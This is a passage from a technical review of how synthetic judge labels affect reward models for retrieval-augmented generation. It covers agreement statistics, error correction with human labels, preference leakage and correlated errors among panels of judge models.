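| Medical, by Falcon | 61.6 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Wikipedia, by Falcon | 62.9 | 84.2 | 73.1 |
| Medical, by Llama | 62.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 |
| Wikipedia, by Llama | 62.5 | 80.6 | 83.0 |

All the scores are automatic. Training on either medical or Wikipedia data helped a great deal, and the medical data had no advantage in similarity to the reference answers. On faithfulness, training on medical data scored about nine points higher with both generators when measured by an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Training on Wikipedia scored six points higher when faithfulness was measured by the share of words taken from the context. The entailment result may matter more, since a faithful answer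 can paraphrase, but Yehudai and colleagues had used the same entailment model to filter their training data.

The results in *Genie* suggest that a model given the content along with the question depends less on the domain it was trained in. That would also explain why general pairs helped Ministral-8B on the legal test. Both results are reasons not to spend much on pairs that differ from general ones only in using passages from the field. However, *Genie* tested models that are now old, and those models wrote answers, whereas a reward model scores them.

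### Standards that general data lacks

The case for training on one domain is stronger when the domain has its own kinds of error. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their training data around 14 types of error in medical reasoning. They used language models to introduce these errors into sound chains of reasoning, for example by removing a safety check, deleting a necessary step, changing a number or dismissing other possible diagnoses. A panel of 86 physicians reviewed the results. The questions came from medical exams and case reports and did not include retrieved passages.

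Qwen3-8B was trained on 6,870 questions as a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of the whole answer. It scored 86.6 on the physician-reviewed test labels, where 100 means it separated every wrong step from every right one. The best judge model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4, and Qwen3-8B scored 57.5 as a judge without the training. The test errors were produced by the same procedure as the training errors, so the trained model's familiarity with them accounts for some of its lead.

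Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of a single standard by training with and without the examples of missing safety checks, keeping the amount of data equal. With the examples, the model caught a larger share of these errors, by 20 percentage points. The gain was 7 points for missing prerequisites, such as a test that should come before a diagnosis. The overall score hardly changed in either case, so a developer who tracked only that score would miss these gains.

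Even the full model caught only 69% of the missing safety checks and 53% of the missing prerequisites, but it caught 97.5% of the altered numbers. An omission leaves no wrong words in the text, so the reward model can detect it only if it has learned what the text should include. The legal equivalent would be an answer that never mentions the longer notice period. LegalRewardBench has only 31 training pairs decided by completeness.

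The physicians' review helped, though most of the improvement came from the constructed errors. Without the review, the score fell from 86.5 to 84.8, averaged over three runs. The review had a larger effect on false alarms, reducing the share of sound chains of reasoning that the model wrongly flagged from 5.6% to 2.1%.

A reward model can be much better at catching defined errors than at predicting which answer a professional will prefer. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on notes of doctors' appointments. Gemini Pro 1.5 had inserted errors into the notes, of kinds that physicians helped to define. The reward model picked the error-free note in 98.8% of 80 cases. It picked the note that physicians preferred out of three in 56.2% of 80 cases, where chance is 33%. Gemini scored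 50.0% on that second task, a difference of five cases.

A judge model's standards can also differ from people's without anyone noticing. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied how citations affect preferences between answers to scientific questions. People preferred fewer but more varied citations. Some language models had stronger preferences about citations than people did, even though they couldn't see the sources. A reward model trained on such a model's labels would learn its citation preferences.

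Developers can also write the standard into the prompt. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) trains reward models on several tasks at once to apply whatever criteria they receive. These models also beat the baselines on tasks left out of training. In law, this would let a firm change its rule on citations without making new preference pairs, if it can put the rule into words.

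### Knowledge from outside the pairs

Some errors can't be caught without knowing the field. The best mathematical process reward model that Zheng and colleagues tested found only 31.7% of the wrong steps in medical reasoning. Their own model, trained only on medicine, came fourth out of ten on each of two mathematical tests, against models trained on mathematics. It had evidently learned something general about checking reasoning, but this depended on the base model. A version built on Llama did slightly better in medicine than the one built on Qwen, but less than half as well on one of the mathematical tests. Ministral-8B and the Qwen models differed similarly on housing law.

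Medical facts remained difficult after training. The model caught 67% of the steps in which a false medical fact had replaced a true one. A preference pair or a corrupted chain can teach the model the specific fact it depends on, but medicine has far more facts than any training set has pairs.

Retrieval is a more direct way to supply them. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave their reward model passages from clinical guidelines and medical literature along with the reasoning to be scored. In one example, the reasoning claims that a certain blockage in a fetus's urethra causes too much amniotic fluid, but according to a retrieved passage, it causes too little. Conventional reward models gave this step a fairly high score, while the score from Yun and colleagues' model dropped sharply.

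The benefit was measured by having reward models choose among 64 answers to each question and comparing their choices with the answer keys. A reward model trained on a judge model's labels without retrieval beat those trained by the usual automatic method, which labels a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer. Adding retrieval improved the results further. The labelled training data cost less than $20.

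Other developers have also drawn knowledge from sources besides the preference pairs. *Fin-PRM* (2025), a process reward model for finance, uses a knowledge base that a language model extracted from experts' analyses. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model scores a whole chain of reasoning by combining whether the final answer is right with how much of the relevant knowledge the reasoning covers. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) continues pre-training its reward model on medical text and explores giving it clinical guidelines as context.

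*Quark Medical Alignment* also gives a reason that pairs are a poor source of knowledge. Medical experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they labelled. Such a pair can teach a preference about style or completeness, but not which of two medical claims is true. The tenancy developer would probably do better to add a rule about when notice takes effect to the document collection, where both the answering model and the reward model can read it, than to rely on the reward model to infer it from pairs.

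## Agreement with human judgement

The argument for synthetic labels assumes that a judge model's preferences track those of competent people. Few developers have tested this, and those who have report agreement using different measures. For the same data, agreement can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Human agreement on preference pairs is an example. Some of it comes from luck, because two raters who tossed coins would agree on half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

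kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If the first and second answers are equally likely to be the better one, p_e is 0.5, and a raw agreement of 81% gives a kappa of 0.62.

Chance agreement is much higher when one label is rare, as "unsupported" usually is in RAG. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, had two annotators and GPT-4o-mini check whether the retrieved passages supported each statement in 90 answers. The answers concerned an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The policy brief gave these results for 175 statements:

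| Raters | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| GPT-4o-mini and an annotator (average) | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 |

These figures imply that one annotator marked 7 statements as unsupported and the other marked the same 7 plus 8 others. GPT-4o-mini marked none of these and one that neither annotator had marked, yet it agreed with them 93% of the time.

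AC1, an alternative to kappa, sets chance agreement for two labels at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label, so chance agreement shrinks when nearly every item gets the same label. Rehman and colleagues report both measures and attribute the low kappa to the rarity of unsupported statements. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.615 on the same statements. On the other two documents, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.26 and 0.30, compared with 0.60 and 0.75 between the annotators. Kappa is the more useful figure for a reward model, because a preference pair decided by faithfulness depends on finding the rare unsupported statements.

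All 90 questions had an answer in the source document. Rehman and colleagues left out unanswerable questions because their metrics can't score an abstention properly, so the results don't cover abstention.

### Correlation

When raters give scores instead of labels, developers usually report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau compares two rankings:

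tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a ranking with one pair the wrong way round has a tau of 34/36, or 0.94.

A metric can correlate strongly with human scores for reasons other than the quality of the answers. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared automatic metrics with two evaluators' scores on 96 questions about a telecommunications business. One metric, meant to assess only the retrieved passages, correlated at nearly 0.7 with the evaluators' scores for the answers. Brabant suspects that it partly measured how easy the questions were. A metric that measured only how easy the questions were would still correlate with human scores, but it would give every RAG system the same score. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question.

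The faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with the evaluators' scores. This is a poor test of how well they measure faithfulness, because the evaluators scored factual accuracy and relevance, and the metrics did not use the reference answers.

Small samples are another problem. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) compares GPT-5's correctness scores with manual labels on 40 answers and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.72. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.84. The comparison also leaves out answers that the human rater marked as uncertain, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

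### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A judge model can't be expected to agree with people much more often than people agree with each other. The ratings of Brabant's two evaluators had a correlation of 0.85, which Brabant treats as the most a metric could be expected to reach.

If the baseline is how often two people agree, the judge should also be compared with one person at a time, because comparing it with a majority vote can inflate its agreement. Suppose three people and a judge each label 90% of items correctly and make their errors independently. The three people's majority vote is correct 97% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 88% of items but with any one person on only 82%. Two people also agree on 82%, so setting that figure against the judge's 88% would make the judge look better than a person when it is exactly as good. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*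 (2026), a study of matching images to text, compares OpenAI's o3 with single annotators. The model reached a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 with each of three annotators, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 they reached with each other.

The ceiling also depends on who the raters are. Crowd raters, who need no qualification in the subject, can check whether a passage gives 60 days as the notice period, but they are less likely to notice that an answer applies the wrong section to a tenant's situation. They may agree with each other because they all miss the error. Domain experts can catch such errors, but only if the task lets them use what they know. Rehman and colleagues told their annotators to ignore outside knowledge, so even the anatomy questions tested reading comprehension rather than medical knowledge. Brabant's evaluators worked for the telecommunications company, but their expertise was in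 language models.

Trained raters also make mistakes. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The answers they judged came from 45 systems entered in a RAG competition. For each sentence of an answer, the assessor and GPT-4o judged whether the first cited passage supported it fully, partially or not at all. They gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentences. Chance agreement, calculated from the published counts, is 34%, so kappa is about 0.33.

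Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch, including some from a second part of the study. In the main part, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew. Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges for this task.

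That conclusion rests on one extra person, whose most common label was "full support". GPT-4o's was "partial support" and the NIST assessors' was "no support". The three may have used different thresholds, in which case the disagreements don't show which labels were right.

The rankings of the 45 systems matched much better than the labels did, with a tau above 0.79. At 0.79, GPT-4o and the assessors would put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Each system's score averages over many sentences, so individual errors partly cancel. This helps a developer choose between two RAG systems, but a preference pair contains only two answers, so a wrong label on it isn't averaged out. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports agreement on both labels and rankings for the following year's competition.

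### Two checks on o3-mini

Zhang and colleagues ran two checks on o3-mini's labels, and the checks measure different things. In one, o3-mini kept 97.3% of its own verdicts. This shows that the verdicts are stable but not that they are right, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would keep all of its verdicts.

The 81% agreement with annotators bears on validity, which is whether the labels match what people prefer. The annotators judged 300 pairs with the same criteria, 100 from each dataset. The two figures don't even move together across the datasets:

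| Dataset | o3-mini kept its verdict | Annotators agreed with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebGLM (questions) | 97.9% | 79% |
| Yelp (descriptions) | 98.8% | 80% |
| XSum (summaries) | 95.2% | 83% |

o3-mini was least stable on the summaries, where people agreed with it most. With 100 pairs per dataset, the differences in human agreement could easily be chance.

Seeing a verdict first also sways people's judgement. In the second part of Thakur and colleagues' study, NIST assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the two matched on 72% of 4,165 sentences. That gives a kappa of about 0.57, up from 0.33. Some of the increase may be because the questions were different or because GPT-4o saved assessors from careless errors, but the higher figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

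*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) has the same weakness, because its annotators saw each of the judge's verdicts and only had to say whether it was right. They agreed with the judge on 95.8% of verdicts and with each other on 93.7%, and the paper concludes that the judge is as consistent with people as they are with one another.

The 81% for o3-mini has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. In describing the check, Zhang and colleagues don't say who the annotators were or how often they agreed with each other, so we can't tell how close the 81% is to the level of agreement between humans.

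### From the judge to the reward model

A reward model adds a second step, because it learns from the judge and copies it imperfectly. If the judge agrees with people on 81 of 100 pairs and the reward model agrees with the judge on 80, the reward model could agree with people on anywhere from 61 to 99 of them.

Each pair has only two possible verdicts, so whenever the reward model departs from a wrong verdict, it agrees with people. In the best case, 19 of its 20 departures fall on the judge's 19 errors, and it is wrong on one pair. In the worst case, it repeats all 19 errors and departs from the judge on 20 pairs where the judge was right, which makes 39 errors. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected agreement is

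0.81 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.20 = 0.686, or about 69%

With the 84.3% that Zhang and colleagues report for their reward model, agreement with human judgement could be anywhere from 65% to 97%, and would be 71% under independence. All of these figures assume that both percentages apply to the same pairs.

The reward model's true agreement with people depends on the judge's errors. The model can't learn errors that follow no pattern, so it will tend to depart from the judge on those pairs, which raises its agreement with people above 69%. It can learn a regular error, such as a preference for long answers, and repeating that error lowers agreement. Neither percentage is enough to tell which kind of error is more common. The only way to find out is to have people label some test pairs and compare their choices directly with the reward model's.

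### Judges compared with other judges

Coman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how DeepSeek-V3's labels correlate with human judgement. Their reward models did well on ContextualJudgeBench, part of which uses human ratings, but those ratings don't cover the labels used for training.

Franzone and colleagues compared their judge model only with other judge models. When three other judges relabelled the 1,220 legal pairs, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer. Most of this agreement comes from the easiest decision, which is between an attempted answer and an abstention. There were 957 such pairs, and 99.8% of them kept the same preferred answer. The totals imply that only about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) did. Most of the rest became ties.

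| Label | Raw agreement among the four judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt or abstention | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 0.722 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 0.379 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. Faithfulness has the lowest value partly because 86% of the attempted answers were fully supported. The judges still had trouble agreeing on which answers were in the other 14%, which should be the rejected answers in faithfulness pairs.

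Some of the agreement between LLM judges may come from shared tendencies. When Thakur and colleagues had Llama-3.1 405B re-examine the disagreements between GPT-4o and the NIST assessors, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 in the main part of the study, compared with 0.29 for the additional human judge.

A judge may also treat answers from its own model differently. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models wrote RAG answers from passages with a false claim inserted, and three judges checked those answers against the original passages. Among answers that avoided the false claim, the judge built on the same model as the answerer had a flag rate 4.3 points lower than the other two judges. It may have been too lenient or raised fewer false alarms, and the flag rates alone don't show which.

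### RAG-RewardBench and the hidden passages

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models for RAG on 1,485 preference pairs. The questions come from 18 datasets, and 24 models wrote the answers. Some pairs test general helpfulness and harmlessness. The others test reasoning over several documents, precise citation, abstention, and handling conflicting documents.

Four judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored the answers. Jin and colleagues dropped questions where the judges' scores were inconsistent, averaged the scores for the rest, and paired answers whose averages differed by one to two points. The best of 45 reward models agreed with the resulting labels on 78.3% of pairs.

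To check the labels, a graduate-level annotator judged 50 pairs from each of six groups. The Pearson correlation with the labels was 0.84 overall, ranging from 0.74 for reasoning over several documents to 0.92 for harmlessness. The 81% that Zhang and colleagues call comparable is a rate of agreement rather than a correlation. For balanced choices between two answers, Pearson's coefficient equals kappa, so 81% agreement corresponds to 0.62. If Jin and colleagues also correlated two-way choices, their 0.84 would mean about 92% agreement. Dropping the questions on which the judges disagreed probably raised the correlation, since people may find those harder too.

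Coman and colleagues object that the benchmark hardly tests whether models use context. They ran reward models on it once with the retrieved passages and once without. If the passages were essential, accuracy without them should have fallen towards 50%.

| Reward model | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2 7B | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| InternLM-2 20B | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 71.6 | 67.1 |
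| Skywork 27B | 74.1 | 70.0 |
| Coman and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 7B | 59.2 | 67.1 |
| Coman and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 14B | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| Coman and colleagues, Mistral-Nemo | 60.5 | 63.3 |
| Coman and colleagues, Mistral-Small | 61.5 | 67.9 |

The general reward models lost only about 4 points, and the ones trained on RAG pairs improved. Coman and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mostly measures general answer quality, which they attribute to its fully synthetic construction.

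Published scores suggest that many of the abstention pairs in RAG-RewardBench do not set an abstention against an attempt to answer. On ContextualJudgeBench, Skywork 8B nearly always preferred an attempt to an abstention, yet Jin and colleagues report that the same model scored 70.5% on RAG-RewardBench's abstention pairs. It would be unlikely to score that well if most of those pairs offered the same choice.

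The human check doesn't answer the objection, because an annotator and four judge models can all prefer the better-written answer without needing the passages to decide. Jin and colleagues have stronger evidence from a practical test in which seven reward models each chose the best of 32 answers to questions that require several documents. Reward models with higher scores on the matching part of the benchmark improved the answers more, with an average correlation of 0.80. This result supports only that part of the benchmark and is based on just seven models.

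Some of the pattern may also come from what the benchmark is designed to reward. Harmlessness can often be judged from the answer alone, without the documents. For the conflict pairs, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write false documents, and the preferred answer is the one that remains true. A reward model trained to reward faithfulness to the documents could favour an answer that repeats the false one, so hiding the documents would improve its score. This can't account for the whole gain, but it means a low score on RAG-RewardBench isn't always due to a fault in a contextual reward model.

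### Correcting a judge with a few hundred human labels

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, found a way to use a cheap judge without having to trust it. ARES estimates how often a RAG system retrieves relevant passages, gives faithful answers and gives relevant answers. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes questions and answers from the passages in the collection. Bad examples come from other passages or from a prompt that asks for a contradictory answer.
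2. These examples train three small judges, one for each quality.
3. The judges label a large sample of the system's real output, and people label a small sample. The difference between the two on the small sample corrects the result for the large one.

The third step is called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the estimate is

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

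Suppose the judge marks 80% of 5,000 answers as faithful. People label another 200 and find 140 (70%) faithful, while the judge marks 156 (78%) of the same 200. The judge overstates the rate by 8 points, and subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected rate of 72%.

The gain is in precision. The squared standard error is roughly

variance of the judge's labels / 5,000 + variance of (human label − judge's label) / 200

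If the judge wrongly passes 20 of the 200 human-labelled answers and wrongly fails 4, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 4.8 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.4 points, and matching the corrected estimate would take about 350 labels.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES on two sets of answers that people had labelled for faithfulness, using 200 human labels for the correction each time. On one set, the judge was 84.0% accurate, and ARES estimated that 83.5% of the answers were faithful when the true figure was 85.9%. On the other, the judge was only 62.5% accurate, but ARES still estimated 47.8% when the true figure was 45.8%.

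The second result was partly luck. With a judge that weak, the basic formula gives a margin of about 9 points either way, while the 200 human labels alone would give about 7. The correction removes the judge's bias on average but adds noise each time the judge and the person disagree. *The RAT* (2026), a later statistical model for evaluating RAG systems, adds GPT-4o-mini's labels to 200 human-labelled samples and similarly concludes that the value of the added labels depends heavily on how well the judge is calibrated against people.

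ARES also ranked artificial systems whose success rates differed by steps of 2.5 points. With 300 human labels, its average tau was 0.08 higher than that of rankings based on 1,350 human labels and no judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that ARES needed at least about 150 human labels and that labels from GPT-4 worked less well. They warn that law, medicine and finance may need expert annotators. The judges still worked after moderate changes in the type of question and document but failed after larger ones. The tau of judges trained on English questions fell to 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

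A developer could use the same correction to estimate how often a legal reward model agrees with lawyers. A judge model would label several thousand test pairs, and both the judge and lawyers would label another 200. The developer would take the reward model's rate of agreement with the judge on the large set, add its rate of agreement with the lawyers on the 200, and subtract its rate of agreement with the judge on the same 200. At ten minutes a pair, the lawyers would need about 33 hours. This would estimate average agreement, with a margin of error, but would not correct any wrong labels in the training pairs.

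## How the generator's errors enter the reward model

Two judge models that each mislabel 19% of pairs can produce very different reward models if one makes its errors at random and the other makes them all on one kind of question.

### Random errors

Suppose competent people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and the judge flips each preference at random with probability e. The label favours A when people prefer A and the judge leaves the preference alone, or when they prefer B and the judge flips it:

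p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If o3-mini's 81% agreement with annotators reflected only random mistakes of its own, e would be 0.19. With p = 0.9, p′ is then 0.75. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

The margin shrinks to 62% of its original size, but A stays ahead as long as the judge is right more than half the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between the two answers falls from 2.2 to 1.1.

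More data makes up for the loss. When two answers are closely matched, finding the better one takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.6 times as many at this error rate. The developer doesn't have to label the same pair repeatedly, because the reward model averages over similar pairs.

If o3-mini's errors were random, no reward model could predict them, so even a perfect one would match only 81% of o3-mini's labels. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on those labels matched 84.3%. Some of o3-mini's disagreements with people may therefore follow a pattern that the reward model learned, though the gap could also be due to chance or to annotators' mistakes.

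### A repealed rule

In a hypothetical version of the tenancy example, the legislature has replaced the old notice periods with 120 days for everyone. The document collection is up to date, so the context contains the new section 12, but the judge model learned the old rule from years of web pages. When it compares "120 days' written notice" with "60 days, or 90 after two years", it picks the second answer 95% of the time.

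On these pairs e is 0.95, so the formula reverses the preference. If every competent person prefers the 120-day answer, p is 1 and p′ is 0.05. The reward model then fits a score gap of about 2.9 in favour of the repealed rule. The estimate of that gap is uncertain by about 2 points either way with 20 such pairs and by 0.2 with 2,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the preference.

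The labels also don't determine how far the error spreads. The reward model might learn only that "60 days" is a good answer about notice, or it might learn to penalize answers that rely on any passage contradicting a well-known rule. That broader penalty would affect its scores for answers about every other amended statute.

A test set labeled by the same judge can't reveal the problem, because it marks the reward model as correct each time it repeats one of the judge's mistakes. A reward model that read section 12 correctly would score lower. An error can also be systematic even when no judge is mistaken, as with the short abstentions in the legal pairs.

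### Where errors enter

The judge's labels are only one source of error. The table shows the tenancy question going through a process like the one Coman and colleagues used.

| Step | Possible error | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A model rewrites a landlord's question as a tenant's | It learns from answers to a question nobody asked |
| Context | The label says "unanswerable", but a leaflet in the context gives the notice period | It learns to favour a needless abstention |
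| Candidate answers | Every answering model gives the repealed rule | It never sees the right answer win |
| Judge's labels | The judge marks the repealed rule as correct | It learns to prefer the repealed rule |
| Pairing rule | Two acceptable answers never form a pair | It learns little about which is more complete |

Some of these errors are systematic without being tied to a topic. When a missing web page makes a question "unanswerable", the resulting mistakes may occur in every subject, but they all favour abstention, so collecting more pairs in the same way won't cancel them out.

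Using one model at several steps can compound its mistakes. Coman and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both to classify the questions and to label the answers, and they list this among their limitations. DeepSeek-V3 also filtered the questions, keeping those it judged clear, harmless and fact-seeking. In criminal law, a filter for harmful questions could easily drop routine ones about assault or drugs. The preference data would then have no pairs on those subjects, and the developer could not discover the gap by checking the labels.

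Models that write questions also miss some topics. In *ExpertGenQA* (Shahgir, Lim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote questions about 43 documents from the US Federal Railroad Administration. Its questions covered 73% of the documents' topics when it was shown ten expert-written examples, and 94% when it first listed the topics and then wrote questions on each. GPT-4o compiled the list of topics used to measure coverage, so neither figure accounts for topics it overlooked.

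### A taste for style

Shahgir and colleagues also had reward models score the questions themselves. Each reward model received a passage, a request to write a question about it, and a question as the response. Some questions came from GPT-4o and others from the agency's experts.

GPT-4o then rephrased the synthetic questions in the style of the experts' questions, with instructions to keep the meaning. The scores rose sharply, above those of the experts' own questions. This happened with two leading reward models of the time, Nemotron-70B and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

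GPT-4o's scores as a judge of the synthetic questions were also a poor guide to their usefulness for training. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small retrieval model on each set of synthetic questions and tested it on the experts' questions. It ranked the right passage first for 37.0% of the experts' questions after training on the best set and 27.6% after training on the worst, though GPT-4o gave the sets similar scores.

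This experiment tested questions, whereas reward models normally score answers. Both reward models were also general-purpose, so the result shows that they reward style, but not that they learned this preference from GPT-4o. A developer could easily test a reward model for the same preference on answers by having a language model rephrase the rejected answers in a preference set without changing their claims, then counting how many score higher than the chosen ones.

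### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests inheritance more directly. The title refers to a judge's bias towards models that learned from the judge itself or from a related model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 general prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies' answers to new prompts.

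The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose each student wins 60% of the comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, the win rate with its own teacher is 10 points above that, and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The table gives the average score over two sets of test prompts.

| Relation between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
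|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative wrote them (such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A distant relative wrote them (such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of answers, for DPO | 5.2% |

The effect does not appear with every pair of teachers, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The score also can't show which judge is right, only that the two disagree in favour of their own students.

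Style explains part of it. The judges couldn't recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time. In a later run, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

None of the students was a reward model. The closest case is the last row of the table, where the related model labelled answers instead of writing them. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the training method. Another possible reason is that a preference label carries at most one bit of information, while a written answer carries hundreds of words in its author's style. Under either explanation, a developer who has GPT-4o write the chosen answers takes a bigger risk than one who has it label answers from many models. Both developers need human judges or a judge from another model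 family for the final test.

### Evidence against self-favouring in RAG

*Eval-Pair Matrix*, published in July 2026, found much less favouritism when judges check facts against passages. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged their own and each other's answers, which were written from passages containing a planted false claim. When an answer repeated the claim, the model that wrote it caught the error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two did on average. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points less often to 1.7 points more often, so the result is not robust evidence of a general tendency for judges to miss these errors more in their own model's answers.

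Individual judges differed from the average. Gemini caught planted errors in its own answers 6.0 points more often than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught errors in their own answers about 4 points less often. Only Gemini's difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, and these comparisons were exploratory.

Judges also flagged their own model's answers less often when those answers avoided the planted claim. A human reviewer checked 25 flags on such answers and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained some other real error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* attributes the gap to labels that recorded only the planted claim, rather than to leniency. But if nearly all the flags are right, a judge that raises fewer of them on the same answers is probably missing real errors. However, the reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers, so it remains unclear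 whether judges are lenient toward their own model.

The experiment tests whether a judge notices a planted contradiction, not which of two sound answers it prefers, and it trains no reward model. Its main comparison also can't detect a weakness that all three judges share. When answers followed the altered passages, 15% of the verdicts missed the false claim.

The type of task helps reconcile the two studies. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on writing and programming. Checking whether a passage supports a claim also depends little on the judge's preferences. Pairs chosen by separate checks for support should therefore reflect those preferences less than pairs chosen by an overall verdict on which answer is better.

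### Why a panel of judges can agree on an error

One remedy is to replace the single judge with several from different companies and take a majority vote. If three judges each mislabel 19% of pairs, the majority vote mislabels only 9.5%, provided that their errors are independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to a faithfulness check. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

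effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. More judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge 71.8%.

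Choosing better judges doesn't make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on 400 general preference pairs, measured against the benchmark's own reference labels.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
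| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open-weight and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies made few errors, but they tended to make the same ones. Across all six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between companies as within Google's family. The largest panel had the most independent information but was less accurate than the three-model panel because it included weaker judges. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the largest panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

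Even a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language-model judges, and found that language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Agreement among judges can't expose an error they share, because the votes look the same whether the judges are right or wrong. If three judges all learned the repealed rule from the same web pages, they will all vote for the answer "60 days", just as they would if that were still the law. Agreement among the judges that relabelled the legal pairs of Franzone and colleagues can't expose a shared error either.

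### Filtering keeps the shared errors

Developers often also discard every pair on which the judges disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs depend on the repealed rule, and three judges mislabel all of them. On the other 900, each judge makes independent random errors 10% of the time. A single judge would mislabel 190 pairs, or 19%.

Keeping only the unanimous pairs leaves about 757, of which 101 are wrong. The filter removes nearly all the random errors, which more data would have averaged out anyway, but keeps every systematic one. Pairs with the repealed rule rise from 10% to 13% of the training set.

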